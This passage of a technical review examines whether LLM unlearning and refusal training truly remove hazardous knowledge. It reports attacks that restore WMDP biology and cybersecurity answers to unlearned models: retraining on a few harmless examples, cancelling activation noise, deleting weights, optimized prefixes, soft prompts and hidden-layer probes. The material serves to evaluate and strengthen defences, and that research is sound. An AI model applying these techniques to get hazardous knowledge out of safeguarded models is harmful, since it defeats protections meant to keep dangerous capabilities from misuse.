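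They tried three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, a model from 2024: RMU, gradient difference (gradient ascent balanced by ordinary training on the retain set) and random incorrect answer, which trains the model on a false statement for each wrong option. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the material to be kept fell by no more than 5%.

They unlearned with plain sentences but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, because a method that removes a fact should remove it in every format. They tried retraining with six learning rates and up to six passes through the data, kept the best result, and averaged over two choices of $V$. Because there were so few test questions, each accuracy has a margin of error of up to 5.5 percentage points.

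Retraining recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy for every method on Years, MMLU and WMDP-Deduped. Deeb and Roger also applied RMU to Years so strongly that accuracy on the retain questions dropped to 25%, the level of guessing. Retraining still brought back most of the dates, so the methods' failure to remove the knowledge was not due to limiting damage to the rest of the model. Retraining also worked against RepNoise, a method meant to make harmful fine-tuning difficult, after a wider search for training settings.

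They also checked that the test can detect knowledge that is certainly there. They taught a model the random birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half, which left the layers holding the birthdays unchanged. The model also had to keep other birthdays of the same kind, so it couldn't simply suppress all dates of birth. Accuracy on the birthdays it was supposed to lose fell to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%.

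Because these results are multiple-choice scores, they are limited evidence about behavior. Feng and colleagues found that their optimized strings raised the WMDP biology score to 53.9% when the model only had to choose a letter, but to just 26.3% when it had to write out the answer. An attacker who needs usable text may therefore get less than a multiple-choice test suggests. Choosing the right letter is still enough to show residual knowledge, provided the model can't do it by guessing or by exploiting how the questions are written.

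### What the recovery rate means

Deeb and Roger sum up each result in one number:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining}}$$

The original model goes through the same retraining because practice with the question format may help it too. Suppose the unlearned model scores 58% after retraining and the original scores 66%. The recovery rate is then $58/66$, or about 0.88.

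That number makes recovery look somewhat more complete than it is. A model that knew nothing and guessed among four options would score 25%, which already gives a recovery rate of $25/66$, or 0.38. Subtracting the guesses from both scores gives

$$\frac{58 - 25}{66 - 25} = \frac{33}{41} \approx 0.80$$

The correction matters most for low rates. In this example, a reported rate of 0.40 would be hardly better than guessing, even though it sounds like substantial recovery.

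Even 25% may be too low a baseline if retraining teaches a model to exploit patterns in the questions, as it apparently did with Phi-1.5. Suppose a model that had never learned the subject scored 46% after the same retraining, perhaps by learning to choose the longest option. Then only 12 of the unlearned model's 58 points would be evidence of old knowledge. The maximum possible would be 20, so the corrected rate would be 0.60. Such shortcuts are a particular concern for WMDP, but they are less likely to explain the results on Years, where all the options are dates of the same length.

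Some researchers instead report the gain from retraining, which can also mislead. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) ran relearning attacks on 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The version unlearned with RMU regained 27 percentage points, and the one unlearned with a variant, Adaptive-RMU, regained 30. Versions that unlearning had not really affected regained almost nothing because they had little to regain. A model that unlearning has badly damaged may also gain very little, which makes it look resistant to the attack. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), which reuses Deeb and Roger's test, argues that the gain is hard to interpret when models start from different scores, and that final accuracy on the held-out facts is the measure of recovered knowledge.

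At least one later method does much better on a test of this kind. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), researchers retrained an unlearned model on two of five topics for 1,000 steps, and it then answered only 9 of 60 questions on the other three. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. Deeb and Roger warn that a method could hide each fact in a separate part of the model, so that uncovering some facts wouldn't uncover the others. Their test also needs independent facts, so it can't show whether a model has lost a skill such as programming.

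### Facts planted by fine-tuning

On Random Birthdays, RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the rates for the other two methods fell below 35%. If the original model answered nearly every question correctly, those rates correspond to an accuracy below about 35%, which is not far from guessing.

The likely reason is that the model learned the birthdays through fine-tuning, which Deeb and Roger suspect makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse. Its knowledge of major historical events comes from pretraining. An unlearning method may undo a short, recent round of training but have little effect on what the model learned before it. In that case, a test with planted facts overstates how well the method would work on knowledge of pathogens, which a model also learns in pretraining. Deeb and Roger tried only one set of planted facts, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

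The finding is also fragile, because these tests depend heavily on clean data. In an earlier version of the paper, some names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and retraining did recover the information. A reviewer's question led Deeb and Roger to the mistake, and correcting it changed the result.

TOFU has the same weakness as Random Birthdays, since testers have to teach a model about the fictitious authors before it can unlearn them. Both *BLADE* and *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* ran their relearning tests on TOFU. Any resistance to relearning that a method shows on TOFU needs to be confirmed on facts the model learned in pretraining.

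### Soft prompts and the missing control

Soft prompts are the strongest case of an attack that supplies its own answers. A model converts the tokens of an ordinary prompt into lists of numbers. In a soft prompt, the attacker chooses these numbers directly and adjusts them until the model produces the text he wants. To do this, he needs the model's weights and must already know the text.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tried this on Llama 2 and Llama 3 models that had learned TOFU and then unlearned part of it by one of seven methods. For the unlearned Llama 2 models, the attack needed between 3.06 and 3.40 soft tokens on average to produce an answer. It needed 3.07 for the original Llama 2, which had never seen TOFU, and 2.95 for the model that had learned it and unlearned nothing. The differences were not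 statistically significant, so the attack's success does not show that the unlearning methods failed.

They then used soft prompts to make the models produce strings of random characters, which no model could have learned. One soft token was enough for 150 characters, and ten were enough for more than 400. A soft token in these models is a list of 4,096 numbers, more than enough to hold the roughly 980 bits in 150 random characters. The attack was in effect writing the text into the prompt and having the model output it.

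The objection applies to any test that optimizes a prompt or the weights toward the text it then counts as recovered. It doesn't apply in the same form to Deeb and Roger's test, because their attacker never trains on the answers in $V$. Feng and colleagues recommend that testers state how much information their attack could have added and keep that amount within a fixed limit. They also suggest looking for texts that the model will reproduce from an ordinary prompt shorter than the text itself. Finding such a prompt is good evidence that the text is in the weights, although failing to find one proves little.

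What would meet the objection directly is a control model that never learned the material but is otherwise as similar as possible. It should go through the same attack, with the same data, number of steps and choice of settings. If $a_U$, $a_0$ and $a_C$ are the scores of the unlearned, original and control models after the attack, the share of the knowledge that remains is roughly

$$\frac{a_U - a_C}{a_0 - a_C}$$

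This is the same correction as the one for guessing, but with the control's actual score in place of 25%. It also shows when a test can't measure anything. With soft prompts, the control does as well as the original model, so the denominator is about zero.

Deeb and Roger had such a control for Random Birthdays. They took a Llama model that had never seen the birthdays and trained it on the facts in $T$. Its best score on $V$ was 31.2%. The small excess over 25% may come from choosing the best of many runs. They had no equivalent for Years, MMLU or WMDP-Deduped, because the original Llama had already learned those subjects in pretraining. For these sets, the claim that $T$ doesn't teach $V$ rests on how they chose the questions.

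A suitable control is easiest to find for invented facts, such as made-up authors or birthdays, because any model that predates them will do. But the control is least useful there, since invented facts have to be added by fine-tuning, and facts added that way seem to be the easiest to remove. For virology or computer intrusion, the control would have to be a large model pretrained without the subject. The practical substitute is a model whose developer filtered its training data.

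## Unlearning and refusal training put through the same tests

Refusal training is a good baseline for judging unlearning, because nobody expects it to remove knowledge. If an attacker can get hazardous knowledge out of an unlearned model as easily as out of a refusal-trained one, the unlearned model has probably just learned not to answer. Łucki and colleagues made this comparison with three versions of Zephyr-7B: one trained to refuse with DPO, one unlearned with RMU, and one unlearned with negative preference optimization (NPO).

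### How RMU and NPO work

Zephyr-7B passes text through 32 layers. For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. The model uses the list after the last layer to choose the next token.

RMU retrains only three early layers. It pushes their activations for hazardous text toward a large multiple of a random direction and keeps their activations for other text as they were. The developer draws the direction once, before training, so it is unrelated to any subject. When the finished model processes text about dangerous viruses, its later layers receive mostly noise.

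This design already gives a reason for doubt, because RMU doesn't change the weights of the other 29 layers. They still hold whatever they held about viruses before unlearning.

NPO keeps only the half of DPO's loss that concerns the rejected answer, so it makes the hazardous answer less likely without training the model to refuse instead. It resembles gradient ascent, but its updates shrink as the answer becomes less likely. Łucki and colleagues combined it with ordinary training on harmless questions because NPO alone badly damaged the model.

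### The three models under attack

The original Zephyr-7B scored 64.4% on the biology questions in WMDP. The three fixed models scored as follows, before and during a series of tests:

| WMDP biology score | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Training on ten harmless examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Edit to the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Deletion of selected weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
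| Optimized prefix | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Reading from the best intermediate layer | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |

The ten harmless examples came from the general biology in the retain set. After training on them, the RMU model answered about 400 more of the 1,273 questions correctly. Ten passages of general biology can't contain 400 answers on other subjects, so the model must have had most of those answers already. RMU regained 92% of the accuracy it had lost, DPO 80% and NPO 66%, while scores on MMLU, the general exam, fell by less than two points. With 1,000 harmless examples, all three models regained all the accuracy they had lost.

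The three models can be compared only roughly, because Łucki and colleagues retrained the RMU model on running text and the other two on multiple-choice questions, the format WMDP uses. Practice with the format may have helped the NPO and DPO models.

The edit to the activations is better evidence of residual knowledge, because it involves no training and leaves the weights unchanged. Each fix adds a pattern to the model's activations when it processes hazardous questions, and the edit cancels that pattern while the model runs. Cancelling the same pattern for every question can't indicate which of the four options is right, so the recovered answers must come from the model's weights. The RMU model regained everything it had lost when Łucki and colleagues found the pattern by comparing it with the original model, which still had the knowledge. Its score still rose to as much as 54.6% when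 they found the pattern from the RMU model alone, so the recovery didn't depend entirely on the original.

Deleting weights can hardly add knowledge either. Łucki and colleagues deleted 0.9% of the RMU model's weights, 2.0% of the NPO model's and 2.4% of the DPO model's, and every score rose by at least ten points. The optimized prefix is weaker evidence because Feng and colleagues showed that such a string can hold many answers.

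The NPO results are harder to interpret, because a score that stays low may only mean the attack was poorly suited to the fix.

### Why NPO recovered least

Every attack that tried to restore biology answers recovered less from the NPO model than from the other two. Łucki and colleagues see this as a sign of "deep unlearning" and suggest that methods based on gradient ascent may be able to remove hazardous knowledge.

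Some of the shortfall could come from general damage, which would lower a model's virology score along with its other scores. The edit to the activations cut the NPO model's score on MMLU from 52.1% to 45.6%, while the RMU model's stayed at about 57%. But the DPO model started lower on MMLU, at 49.7%, and still recovered more of its biology score, so damage can't be the whole explanation.

NPO's advantage also disappeared in cybersecurity. The original model scored 42.6%, and both the NPO and DPO models reached 40.0% after training on five hazardous examples. With the optimized prefix, the NPO model scored highest of the three, at 37.0%. Łucki and colleagues warn that the cybersecurity results are volatile, because unlearning had lowered those scores much less to begin with. Even so, a method that removes knowledge in general should show some sign of it in both subjects.

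### Answers in the intermediate layers

The last row of the table ranks the methods differently, with RMU best and DPO worst. It comes from the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate activations directly into a next-token prediction, skipping the remaining layers. In the original Zephyr-7B, the correct answers become readable at about layer 19.

DPO left many of the right answers readable. For the best layer, the paper's table gives 48.2% and its text gives 56%, without explaining the difference. Both figures are well above the 38.6% for NPO and the 31.8% for RMU. The DPO model apparently computes the right answer in its middle layers and shifts away from it in later ones. In the RMU model, the readings stayed close to chance at every layer.

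RMU has done well in other tests too. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested models treated with eight methods on WMDP questions that were rewritten as poems or conversations, translated, or preceded by irrelevant text. ELM failed badly, with its score rising from about 30% to 57.3% when Hindi filler text came before the question. The RMU model's score hardly moved, and probes trained on its activations found no meaningful information about the answers.

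These results are consistent with the full recovery under the activation edit, because a reading of the activations shows what the model has computed about a particular question, and the weights may hold a good deal of knowledge that this computation does not use. In the RMU model, the noise enters around layer 7, long before the layers where the answer would normally become readable, so the activations do not contain the answer. RMU stops the answer earlier than DPO does, which makes the answer harder to detect.

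Jang and colleagues also found a hint of the remaining knowledge without attacking the model. Only 40% of the RMU model's replies were a single option letter, as the test required, but about 40% of those were correct, well above the 25% expected from guessing.

### RMU as added noise

An RMU model usually outputs gibberish when it detects a hazardous question. When Łucki and colleagues asked one about the transfer of a virulence factor between microbes, it produced the fragment "Disap" and then the word "Were" several times. A search for jailbreak strings improves a string step by step by measuring its effect on the model, and the gibberish makes that effect too noisy to measure. An earlier search failed against RMU for this reason, which made the unlearning look more thorough than it was.

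A small example shows why this kind of noise is reversible. Suppose the residual stream held only two numbers, and two hazardous questions gave $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$. RMU adds 100 in its random direction, here the second number, so the later layers receive $(3, 101)$ and $(1, 103)$, and the noise dominates both. Setting the second number to zero gives $(3, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$, which still differ, so the model can distinguish the questions again. In a real residual stream with thousands of numbers, dropping one direction removes very little information.

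If training had reached its target exactly, both questions would have given $(0, 100)$, and cancelling the noise would have left $(0, 0)$ for both, with no information for the later layers to distinguish them. But when Łucki and colleagues cancelled the noise in Zephyr-7B only after the last of the three retrained layers, the score rose to 56.7%, so the information about each question must have survived under the noise.

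Łucki and colleagues cite an earlier version of the edit that cancelled a single direction throughout the model and reached 54.2%, restoring about 70% of the accuracy lost to RMU. They recovered the other 30% by computing a separate direction for each layer, so the earlier result had understated how much knowledge RMU left in place. A better edit could also raise NPO's 45.1%, which may reflect the limits of the edit as much as the contents of the weights.

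RMU's noise also depends heavily on particular words. Once a term the model treats as hazardous appears in the prompt, the noise persists through the rest of it. Disrupting the spelling of questions at regular intervals made little difference to the RMU model's score. When Łucki and colleagues disrupted only the words that set off the noise, the score came within 2.2 points of the original model's on the same altered questions.

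In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness with ordinary history. They used RMU to make a small Llama model forget 25 facts about the Challenger space shuttle disaster. Direct questions recovered only 4% of the facts. Adding indirect questions that didn't name the disaster raised this to 80%, and questions that stated a fact and asked which event or shuttle it belonged to recovered all of them. The facts were still in the model, but RMU had trained it to break down wherever the word "Challenger" appeared with a capital letter, though not at "challenger" in lower case.

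### Why harmless training revives forgotten material

The usual explanation for why ten harmless passages can undo a fix was that they share a topic with the forgotten material. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that shared sentence structure matters more. Earlier tests had given the on-topic data more training steps, and when Yoon and colleagues gave every dataset the same number, most of the on-topic data's advantage disappeared. In one test on Harry Potter, training on the placeholder text "Lorem ipsum" revived about as much forgotten material as training on passages about Harry Potter himself.

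In the main experiment, the researchers made a Llama 2 model unlearn ten of the fictitious authors in TOFU, then tried to revive the authors' full names by training it on two sets of harmless questions. One set asked other things about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for different authors' full names, in much the same words as the forgotten questions. When the unlearning had used 50 steps of gradient ascent, the questions about the same authors revived none of the names, while the similarly worded ones brought the names back after a few updates.

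The reason seems to be that the forgotten answers all start with similar words, such as "The full name of the author is". Unlearning made this opening very unlikely but had less effect on the name that followed. When Yoon and colleagues supplied the opening, the model completed it with the correct name about 90% of the time. Training on harmless answers with the same opening makes the opening likely again, and the model then goes on to give the name.

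TOFU's facts are planted by fine-tuning, so this result alone would be weak evidence about knowledge from pretraining. But Yoon and colleagues saw a similar effect with Harry Potter trivia that Llama 2 already knew. Questions about Frodo Baggins and Sherlock Holmes strongly revived the trivia, while passages about Harry Potter did little to revive it, even though they contained full or partial answers to five of the ten test questions.

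They also had Zephyr-7B unlearn a few paragraphs from WMDP's forget set about an enzyme that regulates blood pressure. They retrained it on the same paragraphs with the key terms replaced by nonsense, so that "caravans" contained a "basilican motif". After about 24 retraining steps, the model answered questions about the enzyme almost as well as before. But the nonsense version kept the enzyme's abbreviation and much of the surrounding wording, so the retraining may have brought back the topic as well as the sentence structure.

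Łucki and colleagues had found that question format strongly affected an early version of their refusal model, which was trained only on questions in a chat format. It scored 28.7% with that format and 46.8% without it. Sentence structure is a less natural explanation for RMU, which attaches noise to hazardous terms and has no answer template to suppress.

Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, looked for a more general cause in networks small enough to read directly. They trained two-layer networks to recognize logical rules, such as whether four particular inputs are all true, and then made them unlearn one rule. Gradient ascent stopped the networks from recognizing the rule, but the weights that encoded it pointed in almost exactly the same direction as before. Retraining on the other rules alone revived the forgotten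 one in 46% of runs. With a related unlearning method, nearly all of the weight change during retraining ran back along the line that unlearning had followed.

The likely explanation is that the rules share weights. Unlearning disturbs weights that the other rules also need, so training on those rules returns the weights to their earlier values. A new network that learned the remaining rules by copying the original's answers never recovered the missing rule from such training. This matches Lee and colleagues' finding that a randomly initialized network that copies an untaught model is slow to learn Korean. Two-layer networks are much simpler than Zephyr-7B, but they show clearly how a fix can change a model's answers completely while barely changing its weights. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the same effect mathematically in language models, but it covers only knowledge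 gained by fine-tuning.

### Methods that claim to resist relearning

If shared sentence structure is the problem, a developer can vary it. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o reword the TOFU questions to be forgotten in many ways before unlearning. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the reworded set, the similarly worded questions no longer revived any names. The model also kept more of its other knowledge, because it needed fewer steps to forget.

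Other methods try to make the fix survive changes to the weights. Sharpness-aware minimization does this by solving

$$\min_\theta \Bigl[\,\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \rho} L_f(\theta+\delta) \;+\; \lambda L_r(\theta)\Bigr]$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $L_f$ is the unlearning loss on the forget set and $L_r$ is the ordinary loss on the retain set, weighted by $\lambda$. The inner maximum finds the change $\delta$, no larger than $\rho$, that most undoes the unlearning, and training then adjusts the weights so that even this change does little. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* reports that NPO with this addition was as robust as TAR, a method that rehearses fine-tuning attacks during training, and used far less compute. TAR is a modest standard, since Łucki and colleagues note that it stops some fine-tuning attacks and has no effect on others. An attacker who keeps training can also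 move the weights further than $\rho$.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) adds a different safeguard, BECON, to NPO. On Zephyr-7B, retraining with 60 samples from the forget set raised the biology score after plain NPO from 26% to 63%, almost the original model's level. With BECON, the score after the same retraining was 36%. The difference is large, but BECON is meant to make fine-tuning less effective, so Deeb and Roger's warning about methods that slow all learning applies.

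The developers of these methods also chose the attacks used to test them. RMU looked robust to prompt searches and probes when it first appeared, but it failed once other researchers designed attacks based on how it works.

### Whether "unlearned" meant something different from "refuses"

The best evidence for a real difference comes from another of Yoon and colleagues' tests on TOFU. They compared two unlearning methods, gradient ascent and NPO, with two refusal methods, DPO and training a model to say "I don't know". After harmless retraining on similarly worded questions, the refusal methods lost nearly all their effect within a few steps. The unlearning methods also weakened, but models trained with them consistently revealed fewer names. This agrees with NPO's better results on Łucki and colleagues' biology questions, although the TOFU test relies on planted facts.

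Peleg and colleagues' results suggest that the difference doesn't depend on whether a method teaches refusals. Their method, JensUn++, uses many rewordings of each question to train the model to say that it can't verify the information, even when it has already begun to give the answer. After a Llama model had unlearned four topics in turn with JensUn++, it revealed 3% of the facts when each was tested with its most successful question, compared with 29% for NPO and 95% for the original model. JensUn++ also had the lowest rate of recovery after harmless retraining on all three models tested. That retraining reused harmless questions from the model's earlier training, so fresh data might recover more. Still, thorough training in refusal did better in these tests than several methods that try to suppress the answer.

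In Łucki and colleagues' experiment, "unlearned" described the developer's aim more than the model's knowledge. The word was misleading for RMU, because the RMU model was easier to restore than the one that had only learned to refuse. NPO may have differed from refusal training in degree, because its biology answers took more work to bring back. But 1,000 harmless examples were enough to restore all the models, which would not have been possible if they had lost the material.

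## What hidden representations still contain after a fix

The RMU model's activations contained almost no sign of the right answers, yet a small edit brought those answers back. Results like this are easier to follow if we distinguish what a model stores, what it encodes and what it uses. A model stores information if its weights hold it, whatever text the model is processing. It encodes information if someone could work it out from the activations for a particular input. It uses information if that information affects its output, which a tester can check by changing the relevant part of the activations and seeing whether the reply changes.

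Łucki and colleagues' refusal-trained model stored many biology answers and encoded them in its middle layers, but did not use them in its replies. Their RMU model stored answers without encoding them. A model could likewise encode that a request is harmful and still answer it, since there is evidence that harmfulness and refusal lie along different directions in the activations. *How Alignment Routes* (2026), which traces how models turn a recognized harmful request into a refusal, builds on that evidence.

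### A corrected classifier that still encodes the background

Image classifiers clearly show the difference between encoding information and using it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training pictures, 95% of the waterbirds appeared over water and 95% of the landbirds over land, so the network came to rely on the background. Its accuracy averaged 98.1% but was only 74.9% on the worst combination of bird and background.

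They then replaced the network's last layer with a new one trained on a small set of pictures in which the background did not predict the kind of bird. The other layers stayed frozen. Accuracy on the worst combination rose to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell to 94.2%.

This fix largely worked when judged by behavior. But the frozen layers still compute the same activations, so they encode the background as well as before. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) makes the same general point, that last-layer retraining changes how much a misleading feature contributes to the prediction but not how easily a linear probe can read that feature. Anyone with the network could train another last layer that sorts the pictures by background.

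A network can also encode something it does not use at all. Kirichenko and colleagues made pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a coat or a dress in the bottom half. The halves always matched in training, and the network learned to look only at the digit. When the halves disagreed, it misclassified every picture in the worst group. Yet a simple classifier trained on the network's internal features could identify the clothing with high accuracy. This worked less well when the bottom half held a photograph of a car or a truck, which is much harder to learn than a digit. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) later used last-layer retraining to measure what a network's features encode.

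The repair is less complete when the earlier layers mix the two kinds of information. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the repair on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign cases had colored patches stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant ones did. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%, but lowered it on benign lesions without a patch from 94.3% to 77.7%. The new last layer ignored 96% of the features. Some of those it kept responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one, so the misleading information could still affect the output.

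### What each intervention counts as success

Circuit breaking is the best-known attempt to stop a language model from using what it encodes. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, trained small add-on matrices, called adapters, to make this loss small:

$$c_s\,\max\bigl(0,\ \cos(h(x_s), h_0(x_s))\bigr) \;+\; c_r\,\lVert h(x_r) - h_0(x_r)\rVert$$

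As with RMU, $h$ is the activations of the model in training and $h_0$ is those of the original. The texts $x_s$ are harmful, and the texts $x_r$ are ones on which the model should stay the same. The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so the first term turns the activations for harmful text away from their old direction. Its weight $c_s$ falls by half during training, while $c_r$ rises from zero to the same level. The training texts include harmful replies without the requests, so that even a model that already refuses produces harmful activations.

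Zou and colleagues say they aim to remove a model's ability to produce harmful output, but their evidence is about residual behavior. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average success rate over plain requests and nine kinds of attack fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, and scores on general tests hardly changed. When the attacker wrote the opening of the reply, the rate fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. These are large improvements for a 2024 model, but a model can meet the training objective without losing any information. For example, rotating the original activations $(3, 1)$ by 90 degrees gives $(-1, 3)$. The cosine between the two vectors is zero, as the training objective specifies, and reversing the rotation recovers $(3, 1)$ exactly.

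Other interventions add or remove a direction in the activations. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes one way to find a "safety direction" by subtracting the model's internal representations of harmless replies from those of harmful ones. A developer can push the activations along such a direction while the model runs. *BarrierSteer* (2026) instead learns which region of the activations is safe and steers toward it, and compares this method with suppressing a single direction. Steering leaves the stored knowledge in place, so it can meet only a behavioral standard.

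Removing a direction can meet a somewhat stricter standard. LEACE, a method for erasing a concept from activations, guarantees that no linear probe can predict the concept from what remains. The guarantee covers only probes that add up the activations with fixed weights, so a more flexible probe might still succeed.

Removing a feature can also damage another feature that shares its direction. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) showed this in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, using a toy network that compresses 16 inputs into four numbers and then reconstructs them. They placed two features, A and B, at opposite ends of one direction. Before any intervention, the network's output for B ranked a random input with B above a random input without it 85% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Removing B's direction reduced this to chance but more than doubled the error on A, and LEACE did almost the same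 damage. Training the network to suppress only its output for B also reduced the ranking to chance, without affecting A. A developer who looks only at outputs would reasonably prefer the suppressed network, even though it still encodes B.

Sparse autoencoders allow finer edits. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active for any input. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognizable concept, and the developer turns down the ones connected with the hazardous subject. The edit succeeds if those features stay suppressed, but hazardous information spread over other features would remain. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) make this objection to feature editing and to steering in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, and propose training the model against probes that try to read the forgotten answers.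 This proposal comes closest to a standard based on residual knowledge, although it depends on which probes the developer trains.

### How an output can hide what the hidden state encodes

Reisizadeh and colleagues support their proposal with a theorem about the last step of a language model. The model multiplies its final hidden state $R$, a list of numbers, by a matrix $W$ to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. It then converts the scores into probabilities that depend only on the differences between them, so adding 5 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Moving $R$ in a direction that raises all the scores equally therefore has no effect on the output.

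Suppose the hidden state has two numbers, $(r_1, r_2)$, and the vocabulary has two answers, 1948 and 1949:

$$\text{score}(1948) = r_1 + 2r_2, \qquad \text{score}(1949) = -r_1 + 2r_2$$

Let $r_1$ be 0.5 for both questions. Let $r_2$ be 1 when the question is about the founding of the World Health Organization, in 1948, and −1 when it is about the founding of NATO, in 1949. The scores for 1948 and 1949 are then 2.5 and 1.5 on the first question, and −1.5 and −2.5 on the second. The difference is 1 both times, so the model gives 1948 a probability of 73% on either question. Its output carries no information about the right answer, but $r_2$ separates the two cases. A new output layer that scored 1948 by $r_2$ and 1949 by $-r_2$ would favor the right answer for both questions.

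The theorem covers directions that are only nearly invisible. A direction $v$ of length 1 is $\varepsilon$-insensitive if one unit of movement along it changes every score by the same amount, give or take $\varepsilon$. Reisizadeh and colleagues write the hidden state as

$$R = r_0 + (\mu_S + \zeta)\,v + \xi$$

$S$ is the secret, such as the right answer, and $r_0$ is the average hidden state. The number $\mu_S$ is the average position along $v$ for that secret, $\zeta$ is random variation along $v$, and $\xi$ is everything at right angles to $v$. They assume that $\zeta$ follows a bell curve with variance $\tau^2$, and that $\zeta$ and $\xi$ are independent of both the secret and the context $C$, which consists of the prompt and the text so far. With $Z$ for the next token, they derive

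$$I(S;R) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\log\!\left(1 + \frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right), \qquad I(S;Z \mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$$

$I$ is mutual information, and $N$ is entropy power, a measure of how widely a continuous quantity spreads. In the example, $\varepsilon$ is 0, so the output reveals nothing. If the two coefficients of $r_2$ were 2.1 and 1.9, $\varepsilon$ would be 0.1, and the output could reveal at most about 0.014 bits. The upper bound on the information in the output depends on the last layer, while the lower bound on the information in the hidden state depends on the layers before it. Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that a fix can reduce the output's upper bound to zero and leave the hidden state's lower bound arbitrarily high.

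### Where the theorem falls short

The lower bound is uninformative for the secrets that matter here. Entropy power is zero for any quantity that takes finitely many values, because such a quantity has no continuous spread. If the secret is one of four options in WMDP, or one of a hundred possible years, the bound becomes $\tfrac12\log 1 = 0$. It then shows only that the hidden state holds zero or more information, which is always true. Reisizadeh and colleagues treat meaning as continuous, as research on sentence embeddings often does. But they define the secret as a function of the model's response, and responses of a given length take only finitely many values, so the secret does too.

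The point holds without this bound. If we add random variation with a standard deviation of 0.5 to $r_2$ in the example, judging by the sign of $r_2$ gives the wrong answer about 2.3% of the time, so the hidden state still carries at least 0.84 of the possible 1 bit.

The assumption about noise is harder to repair. A language model ordinarily computes the same hidden state for the same context, so the noise $\zeta$ cannot be both random and independent of the context. The two bounds also measure different things, because the upper bound on the output holds the context fixed, whereas the lower bound on the hidden state averages over contexts. In an ordinary model, the quantity bounded at the output is zero whatever the output layer does, because a fixed context determines the next-token probabilities.

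Averaging over contexts creates another problem. In the example, $r_2$ might record only which organization the question was about. Someone who already knew the two dates could use that to work out the right answer, so by this measure the hidden state contains a full bit about the date even in a model that never learned any history. Deeb and Roger's definition of removal avoids this because it depends on whether the weights would change if the fact itself were different.

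The theorem also does not show that real unlearning methods create insensitive directions. Llama 2 computes scores for 32,000 tokens from a hidden state of 4,096 numbers. With so many more scores than numbers, there may be no direction that changes every score by exactly the same amount. Experiments are needed to determine whether the hidden states of unlearned models contain answers that their outputs do not reveal.

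### Reading answers out of the middle of a model

Earlier probes mostly tested whether someone could pick the right option from a model's activations. Reisizadeh and colleagues instead trained probes that write out an answer. For each layer, they attached a copy of the unlearned model's output layer to that layer's activations, trained the copy on 80% of the forget set, and tested it on the other 20%.

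The researchers used a different set of questions for each of three models. For a Llama model with one billion parameters, they used 400 questions from TOFU about 20 fictitious authors. For Llama 2, they used 100 BBC articles and 100 questions about the news from MUSE, a benchmark for forgetting news articles and books. For Zephyr-7B, they rewrote the biology part of WMDP as open questions, and another language model graded how much of the hazardous answer each reply contained.

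On TOFU, nearly all the methods left more information readable in the hidden layers than appeared in the output. On MUSE, the unlearned models reproduced almost none of the articles, but the probes recovered a good deal of the text. Asked when Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, the model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, while the probe four layers from the end gave the correct year, 2005.

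On WMDP, probes recovered substantial hazardous content from models treated with gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO (a simplified version of NPO), although the models' replies contained almost none. RMU did worse than NPO and SimNPO under these probes, although it scored best of the three on the multiple-choice test. This fits what Łucki and colleagues found when they restored the RMU model, but conflicts with the earlier impression that RMU leaves nothing for probes to recover.

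Some of the knowledge the probe recovers may come from its own training rather than from the model. The probe is called lightweight, but for Llama 2 it has about 131 million trainable parameters. TOFU has 20 questions for each author, and Reisizadeh and colleagues do not report keeping any author out of the training portion. A random split would put about 16 questions on each author in training and four in the test. A probe that has learned an author's birthplace, genre and book titles in training can answer some of the test questions from those alone. Feng and colleagues' Phi-1.5 improved on TOFU questions even about people who did not appear in its training data.

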